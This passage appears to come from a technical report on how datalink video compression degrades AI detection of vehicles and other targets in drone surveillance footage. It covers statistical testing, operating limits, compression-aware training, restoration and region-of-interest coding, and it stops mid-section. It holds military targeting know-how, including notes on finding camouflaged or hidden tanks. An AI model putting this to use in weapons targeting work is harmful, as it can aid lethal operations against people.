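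A video question-answering model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a confidence threshold tuned on 15 to 18 frames let the model answer 63.7% of questions. With fewer frames, it answered 53.7%, but its error rate on those answers stayed near 9%.

Lowering the threshold for compressed video is a legitimate remedy if engineers choose the new threshold on separate transmitted footage before the test. If they choose the best threshold for each bitrate after seeing the test results, they measure a system that nobody can operate, because an operator would need the answers in advance to set it. Choosing the best of many thresholds also inflates the score somewhat by chance.

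Choosing a threshold on clean footage is risky even when engineers do it in advance. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that set thresholds on images similar to the training data and then changed the conditions. In one, the detector's errors were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibrating the confidence scores for fog made them more reliable, but fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. Changing the threshold can recover only targets that the model still detects with some confidence.

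### Comparing the two versions

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 targets. The model finds 850 of them in the clean version and 800 in the transmitted one.

| | Found in transmitted | Missed in transmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clean | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| Missed in clean | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 910 targets with the same result in both versions carry no information about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the 70 lost and the 20 gained:

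χ² = (70 − 20)² / (70 + 20) = 2,500 / 90 = 27.8

If the link made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a value above 3.84 would occur in about 5% of tests. A value of 27.8 is strong evidence of a real loss, provided the targets are independent. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 targets with the same recalls would give only 8.7, because differences between the sets would add noise. This added sensitivity is the reason to run both versions of the same scenes.

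For a rare type of target, the counts may be too small for this formula. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the test to compare text classifiers, switches to the mid-p version when fewer than 20 cases change. The mid-p test performed well when Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the alternatives in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*.

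### Why frames are not independent

A parked truck that stays in view for a minute at 15 frames per second appears in 900 frames. The model will probably find it in most of them or miss it in most of them, so the 900 results are closer to one independent observation than to 900. Results for different trucks in the same scene are also related, because the trucks share the light, the background and the state of the link.

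Resampling whole scenes, known as a clustered bootstrap, accounts for this. For a test with ten scenes, a computer draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every target in each drawn scene, in both versions. It calculates the change in recall, then repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a test of question answering on aerial video, sets out this procedure for 100 pairs of visible and infrared videos with twelve questions each. It defaults to 10,000 repetitions and recalculates every difference in each one.

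McNemar's test also has a version for grouped data, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses for a medical survey:

χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ²

Here dₖ is the number lost minus the number gained in scene k, divided by the number of targets in that scene. Suppose the 1,000 targets come from ten scenes with 100 targets each. The same net loss of 50 can then mean very different things:

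| Net loss in the ten scenes | Plain McNemar | Grouped McNemar | Loss of recall, 95% interval from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 27.8 | 8.9 | 4 to 6 points |
| 50 in one scene, 0 in the other nine | 27.8 | 1.0 | 0 to 15 points |

In the second row, recall in the bad scene falls from 0.85 to 0.35. About 35% of the random draws leave that scene out and show no loss, while some include it three times and show a loss of 15 points. The plain test can't distinguish the two rows. Ten scenes are too few for precise intervals by either method, and more frames of the same ten scenes would hardly help.

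Testers also have to decide what counts as a scene. Qi and colleagues resampled 61 scenes. Xu resampled video sequences but warned that the development intervals were too narrow, because 43 of the 47 sequences came from one location. For a drone, all the clips from one flight over one place should usually be resampled together as one scene.

### What to report

Separate recall curves for targets of different size, contrast and motion are more useful than a single recall figure for each bitrate, which would hide the targets that compression removes first. Size, contrast and motion should all be measured on the clean recording. Gandor and Nalepa found that accuracy for small objects started lower and fell faster as compression increased. They also point out that such curves are smooth enough for testers to sample only a few settings.

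Combining the categories takes more data because it splits the targets into smaller groups. Three sizes, three levels of contrast and two kinds of motion make 18 groups, so 1,000 targets would average about 56 per group. At a recall of 0.8, the margin of error for each group is about 10 percentage points either way, and larger if the targets share scenes.

False alarms need a separate limit. Chrabot required a radar codec to keep at least 90% of the detector's original detections and to add no more than 10% of that original number as new detections. One radar image compressed with JPEG2000 met the first condition but had 15 times the permitted number of new detections. Chrabot used the detector's output on uncompressed data as the reference, but a video test should use human labels. False alarms per hour are easier to interpret than a percentage. At 15 frames per second, false alarms in 1%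 of frames affect 540 frames per hour.

The test report should also give results for the worst scenes, because O'Byrne and colleagues found that results at strong compression varied widely between scenes. A commander planning a night flight over a town would want the result for night scenes rather than the average across all scenes.

Finally, the overall score depends on how much time the drone spends at each bitrate. In this invented example, the model is the same throughout:

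| Link | Recall | Test with equal shares | Short-range mission | Long-range mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Mbit/s | 0.88 | 33% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 Mbit/s | 0.75 | 33% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.2 Mbit/s | 0.40 | 33% | 5% | 40% |
| No video | 0 | – | 0% | 10% |
| Overall recall | | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Leaving out the time without video would raise the long-range figure to 0.62, but it would ignore the targets missed during that time. The calculation also assumes that targets are equally common at every bitrate. If a drone meets most of its targets far from the ground station, where the link is weak, even 0.56 is too high. Reporting recall separately for each bitrate lets users weight the results to match their own conditions.

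### Turning results into operating limits

If a mission needs a recall of at least 0.7, the model in this example meets the requirement at 0.8 Mbit/s but not at 0.2. After testing a few bitrates between these, engineers could set a minimum bitrate below which the software warns the operator that the road may not be empty even if no detections appear. The boxes that still appear may be worth showing, since precision often stays high. The operator could also fly closer or switch to a smaller area.

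A minimum bitrate for using the model is practical only if the link usually meets it. On the Turkish network that Mehmood and colleagues tested, video arrived at about 4 Mbit/s or more 95% of the time, so a minimum of 4 Mbit/s would seldom interrupt the model's use. A minimum of 10 Mbit/s would prevent its use more than 99% of the time on that network, but almost never on their private network in Norway.

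Bitrate is a crude limit, however, because 0.8 Mbit/s can give a good picture from a still camera and a poor one from a moving camera. The quantization parameter is more informative, and a ground station can read it from the video stream while decoding. A combined limit on quantization, frame rate and lost packets would cover most of the ways the link degrades the picture. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* likewise recommends monitoring the input directly, because the model's output gives little sign that conditions have changed.

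Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, built a live check that adjusts the threshold instead of giving a warning. It measures twelve properties of each picture, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and calculates a score L for how closely they resemble the training pictures. The threshold is then

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 (L − 33)) + ½

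with a maximum of 0.7. A picture with a score of 33 gets a threshold of 0.5, and one with a score of 23 gets about 0.05, so the detector reports even weak signs of a pedestrian.

With an adaptive threshold instead of a fixed one of 0.7, one detector's average recall on street pictures rose from 0.43 to 0.47, and its precision fell only from 0.996 to 0.984. A threshold of 0.7 is strict, so a lower fixed threshold might have achieved much of the same gain. A test that uses an adaptive threshold like this can still be fair if engineers set the formula in advance.

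Kees and colleagues tested darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a sensor fault, but not compression. They acknowledge that their check rates the picture as a whole, so a sharp view of a town could pass even if the codec had smoothed away the one faint truck in it. The check measures quality by resemblance to the training pictures, so badly compressed video might also pass if the model had been trained on such video.

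When a target leaves no trace in the received picture, the flat patch looks the same as empty ground, so no check on that picture can reveal the target. After the drone lands, the crew can run the same model on the onboard recording. The targets that it finds there but missed in the received video show how much the link reduced recognition on that flight. The Range Commanders Council similarly advises starting by using compressed video alongside uncompressed video. This comparison is impossible for drones that don't come back, so the limits have to be based on tests made beforehand.

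## Whether training on compressed pictures helps

If a test at transmitted quality shows that a model misses too many targets, the cheapest remedy is usually compression-aware training, which uses pictures compressed as they will be in use. It needs no change to the aircraft or the datalink. It can help the model recognize targets that are still present in the received picture but look different from anything in the training data, though it cannot help if the picture retains no information about the target.

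### Mismatch and lost information

The earlier target of 4 by 2 pixels illustrates both cases. In the clean picture, brightness jumps by 12 grey levels at the target's left and right edges. After quantization with a step of 16, the largest jump along the row is 7. A model that learned to detect only jumps of 10 or more would miss the target, although it still stands out clearly. Retraining can teach the model to detect the weaker edge. At a step of 64, no trace of the target is left, so retraining can't help.

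Katakol, Elbarashy and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images*, call the mismatch between training and test pictures covariate shift, because the two sets come from different distributions. They distinguish it from semantic information loss, in which compression removes information the task needs. Blurring a number plate hardly affects car detection but makes the plate impossible to read.

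The limit on retraining follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be what is on the ground, X the clean picture and X̂ the compressed one. The codec produces X̂ from X alone, so

I(X̂; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits a picture reveals about Y. Suppose half of all blocks contain a vehicle and a clean picture always shows which ones. The clean picture then reveals 1 bit per block. If the codec flattens half of the vehicle blocks so that they look like empty ground, the compressed picture reveals only 0.31 bits. The inequality also applies to anything computed from the compressed picture, including a restored picture or a model's output, so no later step can get the other 0.69 bits back.

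In this example, a model that treats flat blocks as empty finds half the vehicles. One that treats them as occupied finds every vehicle but also raises a false alarm on every empty block. Higher recall after retraining is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless testers also count false alarms.

### Ways to train for compression

| Method | How it works | Needs labelled pictures | Changes the recognition model |
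|---|---|---|---|
| Matched retraining | The model trains on pictures at the one compression level it will meet in use | Yes | Yes |
| Training over a range | One model trains on pictures at many levels | Yes | Yes |
| Imitating clean output | The model learns to give the same output for a compressed picture as for the clean original | No | Yes |
| Restoration | A separate network repairs the picture before it reaches the recognition model | No | No |

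Engineers usually take a model that works on clean pictures and continue its training on compressed ones, which is called fine-tuning. *End-to-end optimized image compression for machines, a study* (2020) fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each quality level. That suits a link with a steady bitrate. If the bitrate changes during a flight, the ground station has to switch between copies or use a single model trained on a range of quality levels.

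Imitation needs no labels because the model's own output on the clean picture serves as the answer, but training then also copies any mistakes in that output. It also requires clean originals, which an archive of received video doesn't contain. *Robust Salient Object Detection on Compressed Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), about finding the most conspicuous object in a picture, argues that pixel-by-pixel imitation ignores how parts of the picture relate to each other. It trains on those relationships and on the object's location instead.

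Every method also requires choosing a codec for the training pictures. JPEG is convenient because a program can apply it to any still. H.264 and H.265 produce the errors that come from copying earlier frames only when they compress video, or stills turned into artificial video.

### How much retraining recovers in still pictures

Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020) tested matched retraining on five tasks in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*. For object detection, they compressed a public collection of everyday photographs at six JPEG qualities, then retrained Faster R-CNN separately at each of the five lower qualities.

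| JPEG quality | mAP, original training | mAP, matched retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.703 | – | – |
| 75 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 47% |
| 50 | 0.666 | 0.692 | 70% |
| 15 | 0.545 | 0.647 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.442 | 0.627 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.187 | 0.559 | 72% |

The last column divides the gain from retraining by the loss before it. At quality 5, that is

(0.559 − 0.187) / (0.703 − 0.187) = 0.372 / 0.516 = 72%

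By this calculation, mismatch caused most of the loss. Compression made at most the remaining 28% unrecoverable, because better training might have recovered more. The retrained detector did slightly better at quality 5 than the original did at quality 15.

The bound applies only to a detector that scores 0.703 on good pictures. A better detector might rely on finer details that compression removes, so its score could drop by more.

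Retraining can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to compression. When Poyser and colleagues tested distance estimation from a single picture, the error after retraining at quality 50 was 0.050, lower than the original model's 0.059 at quality 95. Compression adds no information, so the extra training itself probably helped. They didn't give any model the same extra training at quality 95, which would have shown how much it helped. If such training had raised the detector's best score from 0.703 to 0.73, the unrecovered share of the loss would be about 31% instead of 28%.

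Recovery also varied by task. At quality 5, retraining recovered 93% of the loss in distance estimation, but only 58% in locating people's joints and 58% in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Segmentation was measured by overlap with the true areas.

Training on compressed pictures recovered similar shares in three other tests on still pictures. *Lost in Compression* retrained three detectors on infrared pictures. *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* (2023) fine-tuned a classifier on pictures in BPG, a still-picture format based on H.265. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned detectors on JPEG pictures of random quality between 10 and 90. Its result for Faster R-CNN is in the table.

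| Test | Compression | Original training | After retraining | Uncompressed or original pictures | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Compression*, detection | JPEG quality 5 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.59–0.61 | About 0.82 | About two thirds |
| *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, classification | BPG, 0.1 bits per pixel | 59.5% | 73% | 81% | 63% |
| Ehrlich and colleagues, detection | JPEG quality 10 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 58% |

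The infrared result is the most relevant to military use, but the loss that remained after retraining fell mostly on tiny and small objects, the ones a surveillance drone most often has to find.

### Small objects gain less

Katakol and colleagues help explain why. They trained a segmentation network on street pictures and scored small objects, such as people, bicycles and traffic signs, separately from everything else. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the predicted areas overlap the true ones. The compressed pictures are in BPG at 0.045 bits per pixel, slightly less than the example drone stream.

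| Training pictures | Test pictures | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 72.0 | 81.9 |
| Compressed | Original | 64.9 | 75.4 |
| Compressed | Compressed | 57.9 | 73.2 |

The scores are lowest in the last row, even though the training and test pictures match. Testing the same network on original pictures removes that match but raises the score by 7 points for small objects and only 2 for large ones, because the originals contain details that the compressed pictures have lost. At this level of compression, using better test pictures therefore helps more than matching them to the training pictures, especially for small objects.

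Compression also removes information from training pictures, but Katakol and colleagues point out that the loss matters less in training than at test time. A detail missing from one training picture may survive in others, while at test time the model has only one picture to use.

Results differ when objects are large. Katakol and colleagues also used 400 pictures taken by a drone flying at 5 to 30 metres. On these, the network trained and tested on compressed pictures consistently beat the one trained on compressed pictures and tested on originals. They attribute this to the size of the objects, which compression hardly made harder to recognize. Matched training should therefore help more when a drone films a car from 20 metres up than from several kilometres away.

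### When retraining made recognition worse

Poyser and colleagues found that retraining mostly hurt performance on one task, recognizing human actions in video, such as knitting or a handstand. The network they tested combines the outputs of two streams. The spatial stream processes single frames, and the motion stream uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. The researchers compressed the videos with H.264 and retrained both streams at each compression level.

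| CRF | Spatial stream, before → after retraining | Motion stream | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 78.9% | 70.1% | 83.5% |
| 25 | 78.8 → 78.9% | 44.9 → 39.7% | 73.6 → 71.8% |
| 30 | 78.5 → 78.6% | 37.4 → 34.3% | 72.2 → 70.6% |
| 40 | 74.6 → 75.9% | 39.0 → 9.3% | 70.9 → 67.1% |
| 50 | 44.2 → 62.5% | 15.3 → 6.7% | 41.5 → 56.2% |

At CRF 40, retraining cut the motion stream's accuracy from 39.0% to 9.3%. The original motion stream got 39.0% on the same compressed videos, so they still contained useful information that the retrained network failed to learn from. At CRF 50, the combined score rose only because the spatial stream improved so much.

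Going from CRF 23 to 25 makes the quantization step only about 26% larger, yet the motion stream lost over a third of its accuracy while the spatial stream hardly changed. Motion accuracy was also slightly higher at CRF 40 than at CRF 30. Something other than compression, such as a difference in how the optical flow was calculated, may have lowered all the motion results from CRF 25 onwards. The harm from retraining is harder to dismiss because it appears at all four levels.

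Poyser and colleagues suggest retraining only the spatial stream and leaving the motion stream unchanged, but they didn't test this. The result is a reason to test movement-based recognition separately on drone video, even if retraining has improved a single-frame detector.

Training on compressed pictures also failed to help in image watermarking, a very different field. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) trained a network to read messages hidden in pictures that a codec had damaged. This training made the network worse at reading them, even at the codec settings used in training. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* concludes that damage done before the reading stage limits performance. A hidden message is faint by design, so the result is weak evidence about clearly visible trucks. It may be more relevant to camouflaged trucks, because recognizing them also depends on weak, fine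 detail.

### A gain of about 1% on surveillance video

O'Byrne and colleagues tried to make their YOLOv5 detector more robust to heavily compressed surveillance video, but gained very little. They turned each of 22,571 ordinary photographs into a short video by warping parts of the picture to imitate movement. They then compressed each video with a randomly chosen codec and used one frame for training. They also overlaid dates and addresses, because the original detector often missed objects behind a timestamp.

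Adding these pictures to the detector's training data raised its F1 at CRF 47 by about 1%. Compression had lowered F1 by 0.13, so retraining recovered only about 8% of the loss, compared with 72% for Poyser's most heavily compressed photographs. The gain may have come partly from the overlaid text.

Several differences between the experiments could account for the gap. Poyser's training and test pictures had the same JPEG quality, while the surveillance detector was trained on a mixture of qualities. But Ehrlich and colleagues also trained on a mixture and still recovered 58% at quality 10. Matching training quality to test quality probably helps, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

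The use of video instead of stills doesn't explain it either. Poyser's spatial stream, like O'Byrne's detector, worked on single frames of H.264 video, and retraining recovered 53% of the performance it lost to compression at CRF 50. Retraining recovered 32% at CRF 40, where the loss was much smaller.

A third possibility is that the surveillance detector was already robust to compression, as it lost only 15% of its F1 at CRF 47. Its original training data included surveillance-style footage, which had probably been through a camera's codec. If so, the detector had already been trained on compressed video, and most of its remaining loss may have come from missing information. A small loss alone doesn't prevent recovery, since Poyser's photo detector lost 22% at JPEG quality 15 and regained 65% of that.

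The artificial movement may also have been a poor substitute for real movement. Warping a still in software can't make a car emerge from behind a building or change the sensor noise between frames, so the codec makes different errors than it would on real video. The new pictures were also only about 9% of the enlarged training set, too few to change the model much if most of the rest were clean.

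Prior familiarity and the small share of new pictures seem to be the most likely causes, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. O'Byrne and colleagues suggest using more degraded pictures and more sophisticated ways of producing them. Their result shows that 72% is a poor forecast for a model that has already trained on realistic footage, but it doesn't show that compression-aware training fails on video.

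### Real codecs, new levels and new footage

The choice of codec for the training pictures can make a large difference. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, tested this on deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a person's face. They trained one set of networks on H.264 video and another on JPEG versions of the same frames, matched for average PSNR. They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that a network rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

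At CRF 40, the networks trained on H.264 frames scored 7.5 points higher than those trained on JPEGs, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 9.9. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the two sets, such as slightly shifted face crops. Pictures with the same PSNR can also be damaged differently, and quality varied much more from picture to picture among the H.264 frames than among the JPEGs.

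Training at several compression levels, rather than at CRF 23 alone, raised the score at CRF 40 by 9.8 points. The network kept 88% of that gain (interval 75% to 103%) when CRF 40 was left out of the training data. This is encouraging for datalinks whose bitrate sometimes falls below anything in the training data, at least if the fall is modest.

Training at several compression levels made the networks robust to compression mainly in the kind of video they had trained on. Between CRF 23 and CRF 40, they lost 2 to 5 points on the collection used for training, but 13 to 19 points on a related collection. On a third collection, training at several levels gave a score 11.7 points lower than training at CRF 23 alone.

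Deepfake detectors rely on faint traces of editing, so they may be more sensitive than vehicle detectors to the codec and the source of the footage. Still, a model retrained on compressed video from one region or camera could have an excellent rate–accuracy curve on that footage but a poor one on footage from other places or cameras. Aliyev and Rustamov used H.264 throughout, except for an exploratory check with H.265 and AV1, and caution that codecs absent from the network's training data remain untested.

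They also tried to make a network ignore the compression level by penalizing it when a second network could work out the level from the first network's internal features. This made no detectable difference. *Embedding Compression Distortion in Video Coding for Machines* (2025) instead gives the recognition model a description of the distortion. It reports better results on three tasks, including object detection, with seven codecs. The description has to be sent with the video, which adds slightly to the bitrate and requires a change on the aircraft as well as on the ground.

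### What it costs on good pictures

A drone near its ground station may send good video for most of a flight, so a model that improves on bad pictures but gets worse on good ones may be a poor choice. Ehrlich and colleagues fine-tuned on compressed pictures only and measured the effect on both good and bad pictures.

| Model | JPEG quality 90, before → after fine-tuning | JPEG quality 10, before → after |
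|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, detection | 35.3 → 36.2 | 20.4 → 29.1 |
| EfficientNet B3, classification | 83.8 → 82.8 | 77.2 → 79.8 |
| MobileNetV2, segmentation | 29.4 → 24.5 | 13.9 → 19.1 |

The detector improved at both qualities, which again suggests that the extra training helped regardless of compression. The classifier lost about 0.9 points on good pictures and gained 2.5 on bad ones. If those were the only two qualities, fine-tuning would raise the classifier's average score once bad pictures made up more than about 27% of the total. For the segmentation model, the threshold is about 49%.

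Keeping two models avoids the trade, and the ground station could choose between them by the quantization parameter.

Another option is to mix original pictures into the compressed training data. In one test by Katakol and colleagues, replacing one in eight compressed training pictures with an original, and giving the originals five times the weight, raised the score on original test pictures from 71.5 to 74.4. They didn't report how the mixture affected scores on compressed pictures.

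### Restoring the picture first

Restoration reduces the mismatch by changing the pictures instead of the model. The restoration network removes block edges and other artifacts that cause errors in a model trained on clean pictures.

*Deep Generative Adversarial Compression Artifact Removal* (2017) tested restoring JPEG pictures before detection with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. Restoration raised mAP by 7.4 points, leaving it 6.8 points below the score on the originals. The gain was 18.6 points for dogs and 16.6 for cats, which change shape as they move and which a detector recognizes largely by texture. A distant truck has little visible texture, so it would probably gain less.

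Ehrlich and colleagues compared an ordinary restoration network with one trained for the recognition task. They adjusted the second network to minimize

L = | T(x) − T(R(x̂)) |

where T(x) is the recognition model's output for the original picture x, and R(x̂) is the restored version of the compressed picture. This combines restoration with imitation, since the restored picture has to produce the same output as the original, even if it doesn't look the same. For the detectors, they compared internal features instead of final outputs.

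| JPEG quality | No remedy | Ordinary restoration | Task-trained restoration | Fine-tuning the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.4 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 29.1 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 35.5 |

Task-trained restoration did best on heavily compressed pictures, and fine-tuning did best at quality 50. A restoration network trained with a small classifier also worked when placed in front of the detector, with a score of 30.7 at quality 10. That could be useful to a military user who buys a recognition model and cannot retrain it. However, it is slower because every frame has to pass through a second network.

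Results from everyday photographs may not carry over to aerial ones. Katakol and colleagues restored compressed aerial pictures of towns before a network outlined the buildings, and found no improvement over using the compressed pictures directly. They suggest that restoration further damaged the features the network relied on. *Sensitivity Decouple Learning for Image Compression Artifacts Reduction* (2024) reports more favourable results for detection in JPEG pictures, with an example of a clock that was missed until the picture was restored. But a clock in a photograph appears much larger than most vehicles in surveillance video.

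### When a guess looks certain

A model can seem to violate the data-processing inequality by using a prior, which is what it has learned from other pictures about what is likely. Suppose a truck stood at a checkpoint in 95% of the training frames, but the codec had erased it from all of them. A retrained model could learn to report a truck there with a confidence of 0.95. If the truck drove away the next day, the model would receive the same picture and report the same confidence, because that confidence reflects only how often a truck stood there in the training frames.

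Compression-aware training can encourage a model to guess at targets from their surroundings, because engineers normally reuse the labels from the clean recording. Some of those labels mark targets that compression has erased, and the model can match them only by guessing. Removing such labels would discourage the guessing, but it might also keep the model from learning to find some faint targets. None of these experiments measured this trade-off.

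Restoration carries a similar risk. Katakol and colleagues describe a street picture in which compression had blurred a car's number plate. Their network could restore the texture of digits, which might help a model recognize a car, but the digits themselves could be random. In military video, a restored patch with sharp edges and a plausible gun barrel could persuade an analyst that the camera had recorded a tank. Showing the received picture next to the restored one would at least let the analyst see how much detail the network had added.

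### Experiments still missing

No published experiment seems to have retrained a detector on aerial or infrared video compressed to the bitrate of a weak datalink. The infrared test used JPEG stills, the surveillance test used artificial movement, and the drone pictures were taken at low altitude. Qi and colleagues measured a 75% loss in average precision for tiny objects at 0.10 bits per pixel. If retraining recovered 72% of that loss, the share Poyser reported, the score would rise from 2.2 to about 6.9. Nothing supports that calculation, because the losses that remained after retraining were largest for small objects.

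Training on compressed pictures also doesn't cover damage from the link itself, because a frozen or patched frame doesn't resemble a coarsely quantized one. Chang and Fu trained an action recognizer on damaged clips and recovered little of the lost performance. It is also unclear whether a model trained on video from one manufacturer's H.264 encoder keeps its advantage on video from another's.

The results from Lenhard and colleagues give a reason to start with infrared. They found that training data mattered more than the choice of detector. In their tests, detectors most often missed targets that were very small, in cluttered urban scenes or in thermal crossover, when a target and its background reach the same temperature. The study didn't test compression-aware training. A useful experiment would compress clean infrared recordings with the drone's own encoder, retrain the detector on some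 flights and test it on others, and count missed targets and false alarms separately for each target size.

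## Sending only target regions, or recognizing targets on board

Retraining can't recover a target that the codec has erased, so the remaining remedies change what happens on the aircraft. The encoder can allocate its bits to the information used for recognition, or the aircraft can run the recognition model itself and send the results. Both methods still lose targets, but for different reasons.

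| Method | What crosses the link | How a target gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Region-of-interest coding | Selected parts of the picture, with the rest coarse or missing | The drone's detector overlooks it |
| Video with still crops | Low-bitrate video and a few sharp stills | It gets no crop, and the video blurs it |
| Feature coding | Numbers from inside the model | Rounding removes the numbers that represent it |
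| Generative coding | A short description, from which the receiver draws a picture | The receiver draws something else |
| Recognition on board | Labels and positions, perhaps with a clip | The onboard model misses it |

### Region-of-interest coding

In region-of-interest coding, a detector on the drone marks places that may contain a target, and the encoder uses most of its data for those places. If a frame of the example stream shows 20 cars of 40 by 16 pixels, the cars and an 8-pixel margin around each cover 3.9% of the picture. An encoder that sent only those areas could use about 1.5 bits per pixel instead of 0.058.

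*Towards Live Video Analytics with On-Drone Deeper-yet-Compatible Compression* (Guo and Peng, 2021) describes such a system for detecting vehicles from a drone. The system lowers the resolution where vehicles are close to the camera and look large, and corrects for the drone's movement before encoding. It also quantizes more coarsely outside areas where vehicles are likely, such as roads and car parks. On 100 minutes of video, it sent 9.5 times less data than the baseline, with an F1 loss of no more than 1.5%.

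Prioritizing roads suits traffic, but a crew that wants to hide a tank parks it under trees, where this encoder would assign the fewest bits.

The general weakness is that the drone's detector limits what the receiver can ever find. If the rest of the picture is missing,

recall on the ground = s × r

where s is the share of targets inside the regions sent and r is the ground model's recall on those. With s = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the ground model finds 54% of the targets. A perfect ground model would find 60%. Retraining it on received video wouldn't help either, because that archive would contain only targets that the drone's detector had already noticed.

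### How many targets the drone never sends

Qi and colleagues measured this limit on the VisDrone test pictures. They sorted each object that the receiver missed into one of these groups:

- A selection miss is an object whose box lies mostly outside the regions sent.
- A compression miss is an object that the drone sent, and that the receiver finds in the uncompressed picture but not in the decoded one.
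- An intrinsic miss is an object that the drone sent, but that the receiver can't find even in the uncompressed picture.

The first coder tested sends every region where the drone's detector has a confidence of at least 0.25, a standard threshold. At about 0.2 bits per pixel, 41.5% of all tiny objects were selection misses, more than compression and intrinsic misses combined. Tiny objects often get low confidence scores, so the threshold excludes many of them. Lowering it to 0.02 reduced selection misses but raised the bitrate and caused more compression misses.

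### Weighing each region's value against its cost

Qi and colleagues replace the threshold with a rule that compares a region's probable value with the amount of data needed to send it. The drone's detector keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.02 and merges overlapping boxes into regions.

The rule uses the probability that each detection is correct, which a confidence score doesn't give directly. Qi and colleagues therefore counted how often detections of a given score and size were correct on separate labelled pictures. Their estimate is (correct + 1) / (total + 5), so 20 correct detections out of 100 give 21 / 105 = 0.20. The value U of a region is the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of correct detections in it.

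The encoder then compresses the region at two qualities and picks the option with the highest

w × U − λ × c

where c is the size of the compressed region. The weight w is 1 for high quality, 0.6 for low quality and 0 for leaving the region out. The multiplier λ is the price of data. Raising it lowers the bitrate.

One region from the test, part of a crowd, had a value of 0.88. It took 4.9 kilobytes at high quality and 1.8 at low quality. At different prices, the rule gives:

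| λ (per kilobyte) | High quality | Low quality | Leave out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0 | High quality |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0 | Low quality |
| 0.4 | −1.08 | −0.19 | 0 | Leave out |

In the test, the encoder left this region out, although 35 tiny objects were centred in it. The drone's detector had produced only 11 boxes there, all with scores below 0.04, so the region's estimated value was far too low. Across the whole picture, the receiver found 1 of 136 tiny objects with this rule, 18 with threshold coding and 10 with ordinary whole-frame coding. The rule makes better use of low-scoring detections than a threshold does, but it assigns no value to objects the detector misses.

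Over all 1,610 pictures, the rule did much better than the threshold coder on tiny objects. The threshold coder was a strong baseline because it used the best of four thresholds and four qualities at each bitrate. Scores are AP on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Tiny objects, 0.10 bits per pixel | Tiny, 0.20 | All objects, 0.10 | All, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 2.18 | 4.58 | 13.62 | 18.34 |
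| Tuned threshold | 4.81 | 6.63 | 18.74 | 20.67 |
| Value against cost | 6.20 | 7.63 | 16.09 | 20.12 |
| Uncompressed | 8.72 | 8.72 | 22.92 | 22.92 |

For the same accuracy on tiny objects, the rule needed 42.4% fewer bits than the tuned threshold coder, with a 95% interval of 26.6% to 55.1%. For the same accuracy on objects of all sizes, it needed 25.4% more. The results probably differ because a nearby lorry and a distant pedestrian each count as one detection, but the lorry takes far more data. A military user could give some classes more weight, but would then have to decide how much detecting a tank matters relative to detecting a pedestrian.

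Much of the gain for tiny objects comes from sacrificing accuracy on large ones. A simple threshold coder that sent only regions with a small detection did nearly as well as the rule. The rule needed 19.6% fewer bits, but the interval for that difference just included zero. However, the simple coder lost much more accuracy on large objects.

The gain may also shrink on a live link. In a comparison of single pictures at about 0.2 bits per pixel, the detector found a larger share of the tiny objects with the rule than with threshold coding in 83 pictures, and a smaller share in 78. Qi and colleagues suspect the overall advantage comes from moving data from pictures with little to find to pictures with a lot. An earlier version that gave a fixed amount of data to each picture failed because crowded pictures ran out. A live encoder can move data only between frames that wait in the same queue,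 and the 15 frames in one second of the example stream usually show much the same ground.

Speed is another obstacle. Encoding took 340 milliseconds per picture on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, but the example stream has a new frame every 67 milliseconds. Qi and colleagues didn't test flight hardware.

The receiver fills the missing areas with flat grey. An operator can then see which areas the drone didn't send, whereas a smoothed patch in ordinary video looks like empty ground. Sending a coarse preview of the whole scene adds 0.019 bits per pixel, a third of the example stream's bit rate.

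### Sharp stills beside blurred video

A less drastic approach sends the whole video plus sharp stills of a few objects. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* tested this with H.265 video at 0.801 Mbit/s and JPEG crops cut from the original frames. A classifier labelled each object twice, once from the video and once from the crop.

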